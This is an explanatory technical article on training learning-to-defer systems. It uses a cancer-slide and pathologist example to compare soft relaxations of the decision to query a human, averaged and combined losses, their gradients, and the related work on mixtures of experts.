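# Training a system to decide when to ask a human: soft versions of a yes-or-no query decision

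## What is being trained, and why is a yes-or-no decision hard to train?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a model together with a rule for sending some cases to a human. The model answers the rest. Researchers have tried such systems on medical diagnosis, content moderation and the sorting of galaxy images. In such fields, a model may match the average expert overall but make far more errors than an expert on some cases. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, give this unevenness as the reason to divide cases between the model and a human.

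The rule that decides whether to ask a human is hard to train because it has only two outputs, ask or do not ask. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually doesn't change a yes-or-no answer. One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no decision during training with a soft query weight, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and to convert it back to yes or no when the system is in use.

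### The slide and the pathologist

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) uses slides from CAMELYON16, a public challenge on detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The paper's set-up is a good running example because every symbol in it stands for something concrete.

- The input x describes one slide. An image network first marks how likely each small patch is to contain cancer, and x holds features of the resulting map, such as the size of the largest suspicious region.
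- The label y is the truth, cancer or no cancer. An expert pathologist with unlimited time supplied it.
- The human answer h is the diagnosis of a pathologist who worked under realistic time pressure and sometimes got it wrong.
- The model m turns x into a prediction, m(x).
- The query policy q looks at x and outputs 1 if the system should ask the pathologist, 0 if it should not.
- The query cost c is the penalty for each question.

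The policy's only input is x. It has to decide whether to ask the pathologist before her answer is known, so it cannot check whether she is right about this slide. At best, it can learn how often pathologists are right about similar slides.

Wilder and colleagues score the whole arrangement by team utility, the value of the final answers minus the cost of the queries:

E[ q(x) · (u(y, m(x, h)) − c) + (1 − q(x)) · u(y, m(x)) ]

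E is the average over all slides the system might be given. The function u is the value of an answer when the truth is y. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, though a hospital could weight a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm. When q(x) is 1, the second half of the formula vanishes, leaving the value of an answer given with knowledge of h, minus the penalty for asking. When q(x) is 0, only the second half remains, which contains only the model's own prediction and is the only half used in ordinary training.

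The notation m(x, h) allows the system to ask the pathologist and then give a different answer. Wilder and colleagues got better results when the system repeated her answer, and in that case it should ask only when her accuracy minus c is higher than the model's accuracy. Suppose that c is 0.1 and that, on some type of slide, pathologists are right 95% of the time and the model 80%. Asking is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 and not asking is worth 0.80, so the system should ask. If the model's accuracy on those slides rises to 90%, the system should not ask, even though the pathologist is still more accurate.

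A training run may go through the same slide hundreds of times, and nobody can ask a pathologist on every pass. The training data therefore include logged human answers, one recorded h for each x and y, and the program looks up the answer whenever it needs to simulate a query. This lets the program compute what would have happened both with and without a query for every training slide, which is never possible for a patient in the clinic.

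The log has to keep individual answers rather than a consensus. Okati and colleagues prove this for squared error. If two graders give a slide a 2 and a 4 and the truth is 3, their average has no error, but each answer has a squared error of 1, and a query returns only one answer. A policy trained on averages would therefore overrate the human wherever humans disagree. Full logs are expensive, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, think it more realistic to expect human answers for only a fraction of a large dataset.

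*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still starts from the same two-part objective, written as a loss, a number that measures how bad an outcome is and that training tries to reduce. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, whether the model or the expert gives it. The paper also points out that the expert may have information the model lacks. A pathologist who has read the patient's history can beat even the best possible classifier of the slide features, so asking the expert may still help however long the model trains.

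### Rejection and deferral

The option to decline a case is much older than learning to defer. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970. In rejection learning, the field that followed, the model receives a constant penalty for every case it declines. The best policy then depends only on the model's confidence. With a penalty of 0.2, the model should answer whenever it is at least 80% sure.

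A constant penalty for rejection makes sense if nobody knows what happens to the rejected cases, or if whoever receives them is equally accurate on all of them. Pathologists are more accurate on some slides than on others. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on each of two types of slide, while pathologists are right 97% of the time on the first type and 60% on the second. Rejection with a penalty of 0.2 sends both types away, because the model's error rate of 0.25 is higher than the penalty. Deferral with a query penalty of 0.1 sends only the first type to a pathologist, because 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87 is above the model's 0.75, while 0.60 − 0.1 = 0.50 is below it.

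Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) make the same argument with a skin cancer example in *Predict Responsibly*, the paper that introduced the term "learning to defer". In their example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rejection rule would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the system does better when the model answers despite its low confidence. They add that a doctor's errors may fall more heavily on one group of patients, in which case a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

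They also show how the two problems relate. The rejection loss has a fixed penalty where the deferral loss has the human's own loss on the case. If the human's loss is the same on every case, it combines with the query cost into one fixed penalty, and the two objectives become identical. Rejection is therefore the special case of deferral in which the human is equally reliable on every case. Mozannar and Sontag obtain the same result by setting the expert's cost to a constant.

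Papers differ in what they call this problem and in how they limit the use of humans. Okati and colleagues call it "algorithmic triage" and use "learning to defer" for work with a constant cost. They include Madras and colleagues in that second group, although the loss in Madras's paper, *Predict Responsibly*, contains the human's errors. Okati and colleagues also replace the price per query with a ceiling on the share of cases that humans may receive. Raghu, Blumer, Corrado and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, use a total budget of human effort, which a planner can spread unevenly, with several readings for one image and none for another.

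### Fixed and joint training

The straightforward way to build such a system is fixed training, which trains the model first, without accounting for the human, and then builds the query policy around the finished model. Wilder and colleagues describe this as the standard approach and cite Raghu and colleagues as an example. Joint training adjusts the model and the policy together, using one loss that reflects the team's performance.

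Joint training can help when a model has limited capacity. A model that cannot fit every kind of slide will make errors on some of them, and fixed training spreads its capacity over all slides, including those the pathologist reads perfectly well. If those slides go to the pathologist, the model's errors on them don't matter, and its capacity can be used for the slides she gets wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag construct an example where joint training does much better than training the model alone. The data contain two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one without error. The model can only draw a straight boundary, which can separate the classes well in the smaller group but not in the larger one. A model trained alone is fitted to minimize average error over both groups, so it will probably end up with a line that suits neither. With joint training, the model can fit only the smaller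 group while the policy sends the larger group to the expert. This gives the lowest error that any system could reach on these data, without a more powerful model.

Okati and colleagues turn the intuition into a general condition. Suppose no small change to a model's parameters would reduce its average loss over all slides. Then the effects of a small change to any parameter on the individual slides' losses cancel out. If some slides go to the pathologist and the effects on those slides don't cancel out among themselves, the effects on the remaining slides don't either. Some small change would then improve the model on the slides it still has to answer, so the model that was best for full automation is no longer the best one to pair with the pathologist.

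Fixed training can also be justified. Mozannar and Sontag show that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, the best classifier is the same whether or not a human is available, so training it alone loses nothing. Wilder and colleagues accept this in theory but reply that real datasets are small, which forces engineers to restrict their models to avoid overfitting. The CAMELYON16 set they used had 127 slides with panel diagnoses. Both approaches are still in use. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists methods that learn prediction and rejection jointly and methods that learn deferral after fitting the predictor.

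But joint training limits how the policy can be built. Under fixed training, the model is already finished, so an engineer can build the policy by any method, including trial and error. Joint training needs a loss from which the model and the policy can learn at the same time, and for neural networks that means using gradient descent.

### What gradient descent does at a threshold

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each of them, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises, and then moves every parameter a small step the other way:

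new value = old value − step size × derivative

The program repeats this thousands of times. If the derivative is zero, the parameter stays where it is.

On one slide, the model gives the correct answer a probability of about one half, and the pathologist is right. Without a query, the loss is 0.7, roughly the standard logarithmic loss at that probability. With a query, the loss is 0.1, the penalty for asking. The policy computes a score s for the slide and queries the pathologist if s is above 0. Currently s = −0.2, so the system does not ask, and the loss is 0.7 instead of 0.1.

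Gradient descent cannot detect this. If s rises from −0.2 to −0.19, the system still does not ask and the loss is still 0.7. The derivative is zero at every score except 0, where the loss jumps and no derivative exists. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) calls such zero derivatives well defined but uninformative.

The way out that they describe begins with a rewriting. An if-else choice between two values equals q times the one plus (1 − q) times the other, with q equal to 1 or 0. Team utility already has this form. The expression still makes sense when q lies between 0 and 1, so one can replace the hard step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs gradually from 0 to 1. Here q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the derivative of the blended loss with respect to s is

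slope of the sigmoid × (loss with a query − loss without one)

At s = −0.2, the sigmoid gives q = 0.45 and has a slope of about 0.25. The derivative of the loss is therefore 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.7), or about −0.15. Because the derivative is negative, a higher score lowers the loss, so gradient descent raises the score. If we adjust the score directly with a step size of 1, the first step takes s to about −0.05 and the second takes it to about 0.10, so the system now asks.

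| Score s | Loss with hard step | Derivative with hard step | Soft query weight q | Blended loss | Derivative with sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.696 | −0.004 |
| −2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.63 | −0.06 |
| −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.43 | −0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

The bracket in the formula contains both the loss with a query and the loss without one. The program has to evaluate both losses for every slide, so it needs a logged human answer h for each.

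More data would not fix the hard version. The average loss over a thousand slides has more and smaller jumps than the loss on a single slide, but it is still flat between jumps, because the slope of each slide's loss is zero there.

Besides leaving the decision without a useful derivative, a hard threshold cuts off the training signal to one of the two branches. If the system asks about a slide, the model's prediction has no effect on the loss, so the model learns nothing from that slide. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), which studies the same problem in simulations with many if-else rules, notes that this zero gradient is mathematically correct. It can still harm training. An untrained model may be bad at spotting very small tumours, so the policy sends them all to the pathologist. The model then gets no practice on small tumours and never improves to the point where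 the policy might stop asking. Joint training is supposed to end with the model neglecting the slides that the human takes, but a hard threshold imposes that neglect from the first step, before either party's abilities on those slides are clear. With a soft decision that puts a weight of 0.45 on the human, the model still receives 55% of its usual signal from the slide.

A small parameter change can also switch the decision for many slides at once, because all slides share the policy's parameters and their scores move together. Suppose 20 out of 100 slides have scores between −0.01 and 0. If a parameter change raises every score by slightly more than 0.01, all 20 slides go to the pathologist. The average loss then drops by 0.12 if each slide resembles the one above, or jumps if the pathologist is poor at reading them. The derivative doesn't indicate either change in advance. The model's training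 set also changes abruptly, because the 20 slides stop contributing to its parameter updates.

A sigmoid eases all of this, but only if its width suits the problem. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* describes the trade-off. A very gradual curve gives weak derivatives everywhere, while a steep one gives large derivatives close to the threshold and almost none further out, which brings back the original problem. In the running example, making the sigmoid ten times as steep increases the size of the derivative at s = −0.2 from −0.15 to about −0.63, but shrinks it at s = −2 from −0.06 to roughly −0.00000001, which is too small in practice for training to change that slide's score.

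### Searching for thresholds without gradients

Mozannar and Sontag describe the exact loss of the combined system as non-convex and computationally hard to optimise, but a small enough version of the problem can be handled without gradients, by trying many thresholds and keeping the best. Madras and colleagues did this, and an appendix to their paper contains the most direct evidence on how gradient methods perform with thresholds.

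They started with a classifier they had already trained to give each case a score between 0 and 1. Cases scoring below a lower threshold got a negative prediction, cases above an upper threshold got a positive one, and those in between went to the human. To control fairness, they used a separate pair of thresholds for each of two groups of people, so they had four thresholds to choose. They drew 1,000 random combinations, kept the one with the lowest loss on half of the test data, and measured its performance on the other half. They drew the lower thresholds from the training scores below 0.5 and the upper thresholds from those above it, so that they tried more values where more cases lay.

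Random search worked as well as trying every point on a regular grid, and it took less time. Methods based on gradients were slower than random search and gave worse results. Madras and colleagues attributed this to the loss, which seemed to have many local minima, points where every small move increases the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

The appendix gives no figures for the comparison and does not name the gradient methods. Those methods presumably used a smoothed form of the thresholds, because the gradient of a hard threshold is zero almost everywhere. If so, the finding is more about the bumps in the loss than the missing gradient, and it is weak evidence that smoothing alone does not make a threshold easy to train.

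The success of random search does not carry over to joint training either. The search had to set only four thresholds for a fixed model. A neural network query policy has hundreds or thousands of parameters, and a thousand random draws would cover very little of that space. Madras and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds act on the model's score and ignore the rest of the input, so two slides with the same score always get the same treatment, even if pathologists are reliable on one and not on the other. For their experiment with a human whose accuracy varied between groups, they had to switch to a policy that reads the input itself, which they trained by gradient descent.

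Wilder and colleagues also report unstable training, but their query policy already took values between 0 and 1, so their result is not evidence about hard thresholds. Their loss averaged the human's loss and the model's, much as in the example above. They suggest, only as an intuition, that the predictions and the policy may be "spiky" in some regions, making the training signal change rapidly. This is plausible because, although the sigmoid is a smooth function of the score, the score itself can change steeply from one slide to the next, and softening the decision doesn't prevent that. To address the instability, they kept the soft weight but used it to combine the two predictions before computing a single loss.

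## How does a soft query decision enter the training loss?

There are two points at which a soft query weight can enter the loss. The program can compute the human's loss and the model's loss separately and then average them, or it can blend the two answers first and compute the loss of the blend. Wilder and colleagues tried both. The averaged-loss relaxation is

q · ℓ(y, m(x, h)) + (1 − q) · ℓ(y, m(x)) + c·q

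and the combined-prediction loss is

ℓ(y, q · m(x, h) + (1 − q) · m(x)) + c·q

Here q means q(x), and ℓ is any standard loss that compares a prediction with the truth y. The prediction m(x) is now a list of probabilities, one for each possible label. The human answer h has the same form, with a 1 for the label the pathologist chose and a 0 for every other label (a one-hot encoding), so the program can blend it with the model's prediction. The last term adds the query cost in proportion to q, so a weight of 0.3 adds 30% of the cost of a full query.

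Suppose a pathologist correctly identifies cancer on a slide, giving it a probability of 1, while the model gives it only 0.2. With q = 0.5, the blended probability of cancer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the combined loss is the loss at that probability. The averaged loss is half the loss at probability 1 plus half the loss at probability 0.2. The two losses are equal when q is 0 or 1, because one answer then has all the weight. They differ only for values in between, which occur in training but not in use.

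Wilder and colleagues call the averaged loss the most direct relaxation of team utility, but it made their training unstable. They prefer the combined loss because it "tends to behave more smoothly". Another advantage, in their view, is that when q is close to 1 on a slide, the combined loss depends only weakly on the model's prediction there, so training can focus on slides where q is lower.

They published no training curves or other results for the averaged loss to support their choice, so the only evidence that this loss is unstable is their own report. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, object that the method lacks a theoretical understanding and "requires heuristic adjustments".

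Both formulas become simpler if the system repeats the pathologist's answer, so that m(x, h) = h. Wilder and colleagues reason that repeating her answer is often correct and that a separate network for m(x, h) only adds parameters. They also trained such a network and reached similar qualitative conclusions. The simplification is mostly harmless for the combined loss but causes trouble for the averaged loss.

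The two formulas allow a more exact comparison than the paper makes. The calculations in the next few subsections follow from those formulas, but Wilder and colleagues did not report them. The calculations assume m(x, h) = h and use log loss, the usual choice for classifiers. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the true label. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 1.61 for 0.2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Below, p is the model's probability for the true label.

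### The price of a wrong human answer

If nothing else changes, the averaged loss is a straight line in q, even after averaging over all slides with the same features. Unless the line is flat, its lowest point between 0 and 1 is at one of the ends, so the best q for any such input is 0 or 1. This is attractive because the soft weight should move back towards a yes-or-no decision by itself.

The pathologist's one-hot answer has a loss of 0 when she is right and an infinite loss when she is wrong, because a wrong answer gives the truth a probability of 0. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so the human's loss has some weight on every slide, and a single wrong answer in the log makes the whole training loss infinite. The usual fix is to smooth her answers, for example by giving her chosen label a probability of 0.99 instead of 1 and the other label 0.01. A wrong answer then has a loss of 4.6.

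But the amount of smoothing can then determine who answers. Suppose half of the slides of some type show cancer, the model cannot tell them apart, and the pathologist is right 65% of the time. The model's average log loss is 0.69. With a smoothing of 0.01, the pathologist's is 0.35 × 4.6 + 0.65 × 0.01, or about 1.62. The averaged loss therefore moves q to 0, and the model answers even though it is right only half the time. With a smoothing of 0.35, which matches the pathologist's real error rate, her loss falls to 0.65 and q moves to 1. The switch happens at a smoothing of about 0.22. Smoothing matters here because log loss treats a one-hot answer as a claim of complete certainty. Team utility doesn't depend on smoothing, because it counts only whether an answer is right.

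The problem disappears if the human's answer is given as a realistic probability. In the formulas of Madras and colleagues, the human's output is a probability between 0 and 1. A separately trained m(x, h) would also solve the problem by learning to output about 0.65 for the label the pathologist names. Wilder and colleagues describe no smoothing of the human answers and do not say which form of m(x, h) they used when they tried the averaged loss, so very large losses from wrong human answers are a possible cause of the instability. They themselves suggest that the predictions and the policy may be "spiky".

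### Why the combined loss is never larger

Log loss and squared error are both convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never runs below the curve. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an average is therefore at most the average of the losses. So the combined loss is never larger than the averaged loss for the same q, human answer and model. The cost term is identical in both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

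On the slide above, with q = 0.5, the combined loss is 0.51 and the averaged loss is 0.80, excluding the cost. If the pathologist had been wrong, the averaged loss would be infinite, but the combined loss would be only 2.30, because the model's half of the blend would still contribute 0.1 to the probability of the true label.

Part of the reduction in loss comes from hedging, so the lower value does not mean a better system. On the slides where the model gives each label a probability of 0.5 and the pathologist is right 65% of the time, setting q = 0.3 produces a blend that gives 0.65 to whichever label she names. The average log loss of that blend is about 0.65, compared with 0.69 at q = 0 and infinity at q = 1. A deployed system must either ask or not ask, so it cannot use the blend that produced the lower loss. Whether minimising the combined loss still leads to good yes-or-no decisions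 is a separate theoretical question.

### How strongly each loss moves the query policy

As in the earlier example, the policy computes a score s and a sigmoid turns it into q. The derivative of the combined loss with respect to s, leaving out the query cost, is

−q(1 − q)(1 − p) / (q + (1 − q)p) if the human is right

q if the human is wrong

For the averaged loss, the gradient with respect to the query logit is q(1 − q) times the difference between the human's loss and the model's. In both cases, the query cost adds c·q(1 − q), which is at most c/4.

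The derivative of the combined loss has a simple interpretation if we imagine that the true label was chosen at random. With probability q, it is a copy of the pathologist's answer, and with probability 1 − q, it is drawn from the model's probabilities. Given the true label, the probability that it came from the pathologist is 0 if she was wrong and q / (q + (1 − q)p) if she was right, where p is the model's probability for the true label. The derivative is q minus this probability, so gradient descent raises q when the probability is greater than q and lowers q when it is smaller. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the derivative never exceeds 1 in size.

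The averaged loss has no such limit, because the log loss of a confident, wrong prediction has no upper bound. The table compares the two for a few cases. A negative number means training raises the score, making the system more likely to ask. For the averaged loss, the human's answers are smoothed by 0.001.

| Soft query weight q | Model's probability for the truth, p | Human | Derivative, combined loss | Derivative, averaged loss |
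|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | right | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | right | −0.50 | −1.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | right | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.99 | 0.07 |

In the last two rows, the policy strongly favors the worse choice, and the two losses differ in how hard they push it to change, which the bound alone does not show. In the fourth row, for example, the policy almost never asks, although the model is badly wrong and the pathologist is right. The averaged loss scales its push by q(1 − q), which is tiny when q is near 0 or 1, so the policy barely changes. The combined loss pushes about ten times as hard. A policy trained on the averaged loss can therefore take large steps while q is near the middle of its range, then get stuck once q is close to 0 or 1. That would fit the unstable training that Wilder and colleagues describe, but it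 is an inference from the formulas, and they ran no experiment that could distinguish it from other explanations.

### What the model learns from slides that go to the human

Similarly, the derivative with respect to p measures how quickly the loss changes as the model gives the truth a higher probability. For the combined loss, it is −(1 − q) / (q + (1 − q)p) when the human is right and −1/p when she is wrong. For the averaged loss, it is −(1 − q)/p in both cases.

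With q = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the policy nearly always sends the slide to the pathologist, and the model gets it wrong. The derivative of the averaged loss with respect to p is −0.5 whatever she answered. For the combined loss, it is about −0.11 if she was right and −5 if she was wrong, and −5 is also the value in ordinary training with no human. So when the pathologist errs, the model receives its full training signal however high q is, because the blend's probability for the truth is then (1 − q) × p. The logarithm of that product is log(1 − q) + log p, and only the second term depends on the model.

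Wilder and colleagues' paper explains that a high q shields the model from the loss, but under log loss this is true only on slides where the human is right. With squared error, a high q shields the model even when the human is wrong. For example, if the loss is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the true answer, a wrong human answer on the same slide gives a derivative of about −0.2, compared with −1.6 in ordinary training.

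The exception is useful if the aim is a model that complements the human, because the model still gets the full training signal on slides the pathologist misreads, even when those slides mostly go to her. It also means that the combined loss does not always weaken the model's training signal more than the averaged loss does. At q = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the average signal is stronger under the combined loss whenever she is right less than about 92% of the time.

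Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, point out the same asymmetry in their own loss, RealizableSurrogate. When the human is incorrect, the loss pushes the classifier towards the right label much as ordinary training would. When the human is correct, the system can either fit the label or defer, with no penalty for choosing one over the other. They say this freedom lets the classifier complement the human. The earlier loss by Mozannar and Sontag doesn't allow this freedom, because it penalises a system for failing to fit the label even on cases it defers.

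### The same contrast in mixtures of experts

The choice between averaging losses and blending predictions predates work on learning to defer. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained several small networks, called experts, together with a gating network that assigns each expert a share of the responsibility for each case. The gating network corresponds to the query policy. They compared three ways of scoring such a system.

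Earlier work had blended the experts' outputs and taken the squared error of the blend. Jacobs and colleagues objected that each expert then learns to cancel the others' remaining error. In a deferral system, this could make the final answer wrong whether or not the system asks. Suppose the correct grade for a slide is 3, the pathologist says 4 and q is 0.5. The model can reduce the blend's error to zero by answering 2. In use, the system then outputs 4 if it asks and 2 if it doesn't.

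They therefore considered the average of the experts' separate errors, weighted by the gating proportions, so that each expert must produce the whole answer by itself. This worked in practice, but a third function performed better, and they used it in their simulations. It treats each expert as assigning a probability to the correct output, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, weighted by the gating proportions.

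The two losses differ in how much each expert learns from a case. With averaged errors, an expert's share of the training signal is its gating proportion. With the logarithm of the sum, its share also depends on how well it did relative to the others, as does its share of the credit in the combined loss. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this matters most early in training. If every expert starts with equal responsibility and a large error, the best-fitting expert adapts slowest under the averaged loss and fastest under the logarithmic one.

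The averaged-loss relaxation corresponds to their averaged error. The combined loss blends the predictions before scoring them. Under squared error this is the blend they rejected, but under log loss it has the same structure as their third function, because the probability a mixture gives to the true label is the weighted sum of the individual probabilities. A formula that accepts "any standard loss" thus covers two methods that behave quite differently, and an engineer who adapts it from diagnoses to numerical grades would switch from one to the other.

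Jacobs and colleagues tested their system on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, using 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four and eight experts reached the target error after about 1,100 passes through the data, while single networks needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them classified 90% of the test cases correctly. This experiment compares mixtures with single networks, so it doesn't test the claim that the logarithmic function beats averaged errors. Jacobs and colleagues support that claim with an argument about gradients but give no figures. Two groups working nearly thirty years apart thus found that training went less well with averaged losses, and neither published the numbers.

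Madras and colleagues also took inspiration from mixtures of experts, yet arrived at the averaged form. They start from the probability of the true labels under a hard decision about who answers each case. Only one party's probability counts for each case, so taking the logarithm gives a sum of separate losses. They then average this sum over the decision, with q as the probability of deferring. They note that, unlike in an ordinary mixture, only one of the two experts can learn.

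### What the soft weight measures

Under the combined loss with log loss, q is neither the probability that the human is the better judge nor the share of similar slides that she should receive. Its meaning is easiest to derive with two classes, no query cost, and a policy and model that can represent any function.

Consider all slides with the same features x, and let m be the model's probability of cancer on them. If the pathologist says "cancer", the blend gives cancer a probability of q + (1 − q)m. If she says "no cancer", the blend gives it (1 − q)m. Log loss is lowest when each of these equals the true frequency of cancer after that answer. Subtracting one from the other gives

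q = P(y = 1 | h = 1) − P(y = 1 | h = 0)

where 1 stands for cancer and both probabilities refer to slides with these features. The soft query weight is the amount by which the pathologist's answer moves the probability of cancer. An answer that carries no information gives q = 0, and an infallible one gives q = 1. If her answers tended to point the wrong way, the difference would be negative and q would stop at 0.

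On some slides, the classes are equally common, the model does no better than chance, and the pathologist is right 65% of the time. The probability of cancer is then 0.65 after she says "cancer" and 0.35 after she says "no cancer", so the best weight is q = 0.3, with m at 0.5. She is a better judge than the model on every such slide, but a rule that asks only when q exceeds 0.5 would never ask her. A pathologist who is right 95% of the time would get a weight of 0.9.

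A query cost lowers these values. With c = 0.1, the best q for the 65% pathologist falls from 0.30 to about 0.20, and it reaches 0 when c is 0.3. Asking her raises accuracy by 0.15, so under team utility the system should stop asking once c exceeds 0.15. The two limits differ because the combined loss weighs the cost against log loss, while team utility weighs it against accuracy. To deal with this, Wilder and colleagues trained models under a range of weightings between classification loss and query cost and, for each real cost, kept the model with the lowest total loss.

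With more than two classes, the exact result no longer holds in general. Fully describing the human's influence requires a separate set of probabilities for each answer she might give. Wilder and colleagues' other experiment has five galaxy types, so a full description requires 20 free numbers for each input, while q and m together provide five.

The same calculation shows that training on the blend distorts the model's own output. Suppose 40% of slides of some type show cancer, and a cautious pathologist finds 60% of the cancers and correctly clears 95% of the healthy slides. The probability of cancer is 0.89 after she says "cancer" and 0.22 after she says "no cancer", so q is 0.67. The model's best output is then 0.22 / 0.33, or about 0.66, although only 40% of these slides show cancer. Out of 100 such slides, the pathologist misses 16 cancers and raises 3 false alarms, so the model improves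 the blend by overestimating the chance of cancer. But if the system answers one of these slides by itself, its answer of "cancer" will be wrong 60% of the time. With unrestricted functions, the averaged loss avoids this distortion, because the model's best output under it is the true 40% whenever q is below 1.

*Explainable data-driven modeling via mixture of experts* (2024) argues that, for mixtures in general, a loss that scores only the combined output neglects the quality of each expert's own predictions and may produce individual models with little practical value.

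One remedy is to add the classifier's ordinary log loss on every case. Mozannar and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of this loss and RealizableSurrogate, and choose the weights on validation data. They say the extra term lets the model learn more from deferred cases, which helps when a complex model has little data. It also reduces the benefit of joint training, because the model again spends capacity on cases that the human handles well.

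*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) uses a similar sum for a system with several human experts. Each expert has a soft weight between 0 and 1, and the classifier counts as one more expert. For a yes-or-no label, the program adds the weights of the experts who voted yes, with the classifier contributing its probability, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get the probability of yes. The curve keeps the loss finite. If one expert has a weight of 1 and all others 0, a yes vote from that expert gives yes a probability of 0.73, so the loss is 1.31 if the truth is no. Gradient descent raises the weights of the experts who voted yes when the truth is yes and lowers them when the truth is no. An expert who voted no adds nothing to the total, so that case doesn't update their weight.

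The formula for q also assumes that the human does not always give the same answer to the same input. *Preferential Mixture-of-Experts* (Pradier, Zazo and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where this assumption fails, because it replaces the human with fixed treatment guidelines for HIV and depression, which always give the same advice for the same patient data. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug to some type of patient, and the drug is the right choice for 80% of them. The blended probability is 0.8 if the guideline has a weight of 0.8 and the model assigns the drug a probability of 0, but also if the guideline has a weight of 0 and the model assigns the drug a probability of 0.8, so the training data cannot distinguish the two cases.

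Pradier and colleagues observe that models with similar accuracy can follow the human rules to very different degrees. Their training therefore puts as much weight on the rules as possible while keeping the loss within a set margin of the best value found without this preference. The preference acts as a query cost with the sign reversed, since it breaks ties in favour of the rules, whereas an ordinary query cost would favour the model. They also warn that the blended prediction is non-convex and that training such mixtures is notorious for getting stuck in local minima. The combined loss is therefore still hard to minimise, though it may train more smoothly than the averaged loss.

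### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

RealizableSurrogate provides the closest published test of the two losses. Mozannar and colleagues derive it from the probability that the whole system assigns to the true label. For one-hot human answers and no query cost, it equals the combined loss under log loss, except for a factor of 2 and a different way of computing q. They note that the loss of Madras and colleagues splits the sum inside the logarithm into separate terms, which turns the combined form into the averaged form. Their benchmark includes the Madras loss as a baseline.

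One test used synthetic data on which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together make no errors. Each case had 30 features. The simulated human was wrong 30% of the time on the cases meant for the model and never wrong on the rest. RealizableSurrogate came close to zero error on 5,000 test cases. None of the earlier methods did, including the averaged loss, although all the methods used the same optimiser, learning rate and number of training passes.

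This agrees with what Wilder and colleagues reported, but it does not isolate the effect of changing the loss. In RealizableSurrogate, q depends on how a deferral score compares with the classifier's own label scores, so a more confident classifier lowers q. Mozannar and colleagues also tried a separate deferral score, as in Wilder and colleagues' formula, and it performed worse. They tuned the weight of the extra classifier term as well. These choices may explain some of the advantage over the averaged loss.

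Their own summary of earlier work blurs the distinction further. They describe Wilder and colleagues, Pradier and colleagues, and Madras and colleagues as all using a mixture-of-experts loss that fails in practice because it is hard to optimise. The experimental evidence they cite is Mozannar and Sontag's test of the averaged loss from Madras and colleagues.

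## What changes if the decision is drawn at random during training?

Madras and colleagues use the averaged loss, with the probability of asking the human, π, as the soft query weight. Their program estimates the average by sampling. Once per training case, it draws a decision s, which is 1 (ask) with probability π and 0 (do not ask) otherwise, and computes

(1 − s) · ℓ(y, m(x)) + s · ℓ(y, h) + c·s

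From here on, s stands for this drawn decision, not for the policy's score.

### The inputs to the policy

In this system, the policy π depends on the model's prediction m(x), which shows how confident the model is, and on the input x, which the policy needs to learn where the human is reliable.

If the policy takes the model's prediction as input, gradient descent can lower the loss either by making the prediction more accurate or by shifting it to change π. Suppose the policy has learned to ask whenever the model puts the chance of cancer near 0.5. On a slide that the pathologist reads correctly, training could then push the prediction towards 0.5, whether or not the slide shows cancer, because that triggers a query.

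Madras and colleagues therefore suggest stopping the gradient from π into the model. The program still uses m(x) to compute π but treats it as a fixed number when computing derivatives, so the model stays a good predictor independently of π. The model still learns from its own loss, weighted by 1 − s, so it can still predict poorly on cases that mostly go to the human. Madras and colleagues say this step "can be helpful" but don't compare results with and without it.

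### How a random draw can have a gradient

To draw a yes-or-no decision, a program can pick a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, and ask the human if u is above 1 − π. The same rule can be written with the logit, the inverse of the sigmoid, where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). The program asks if

logit π + logit u > 0

All the randomness is now in u, which doesn't depend on the network's parameters. The comparison with 0 is still a hard step, so its derivative is still zero almost everywhere. The Concrete relaxation replaces the step with a sigmoid:

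s = sigmoid((logit π + logit u) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how steep the sigmoid is. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced the method as Gumbel-Softmax, and another group independently published the same distribution under the name "Concrete".

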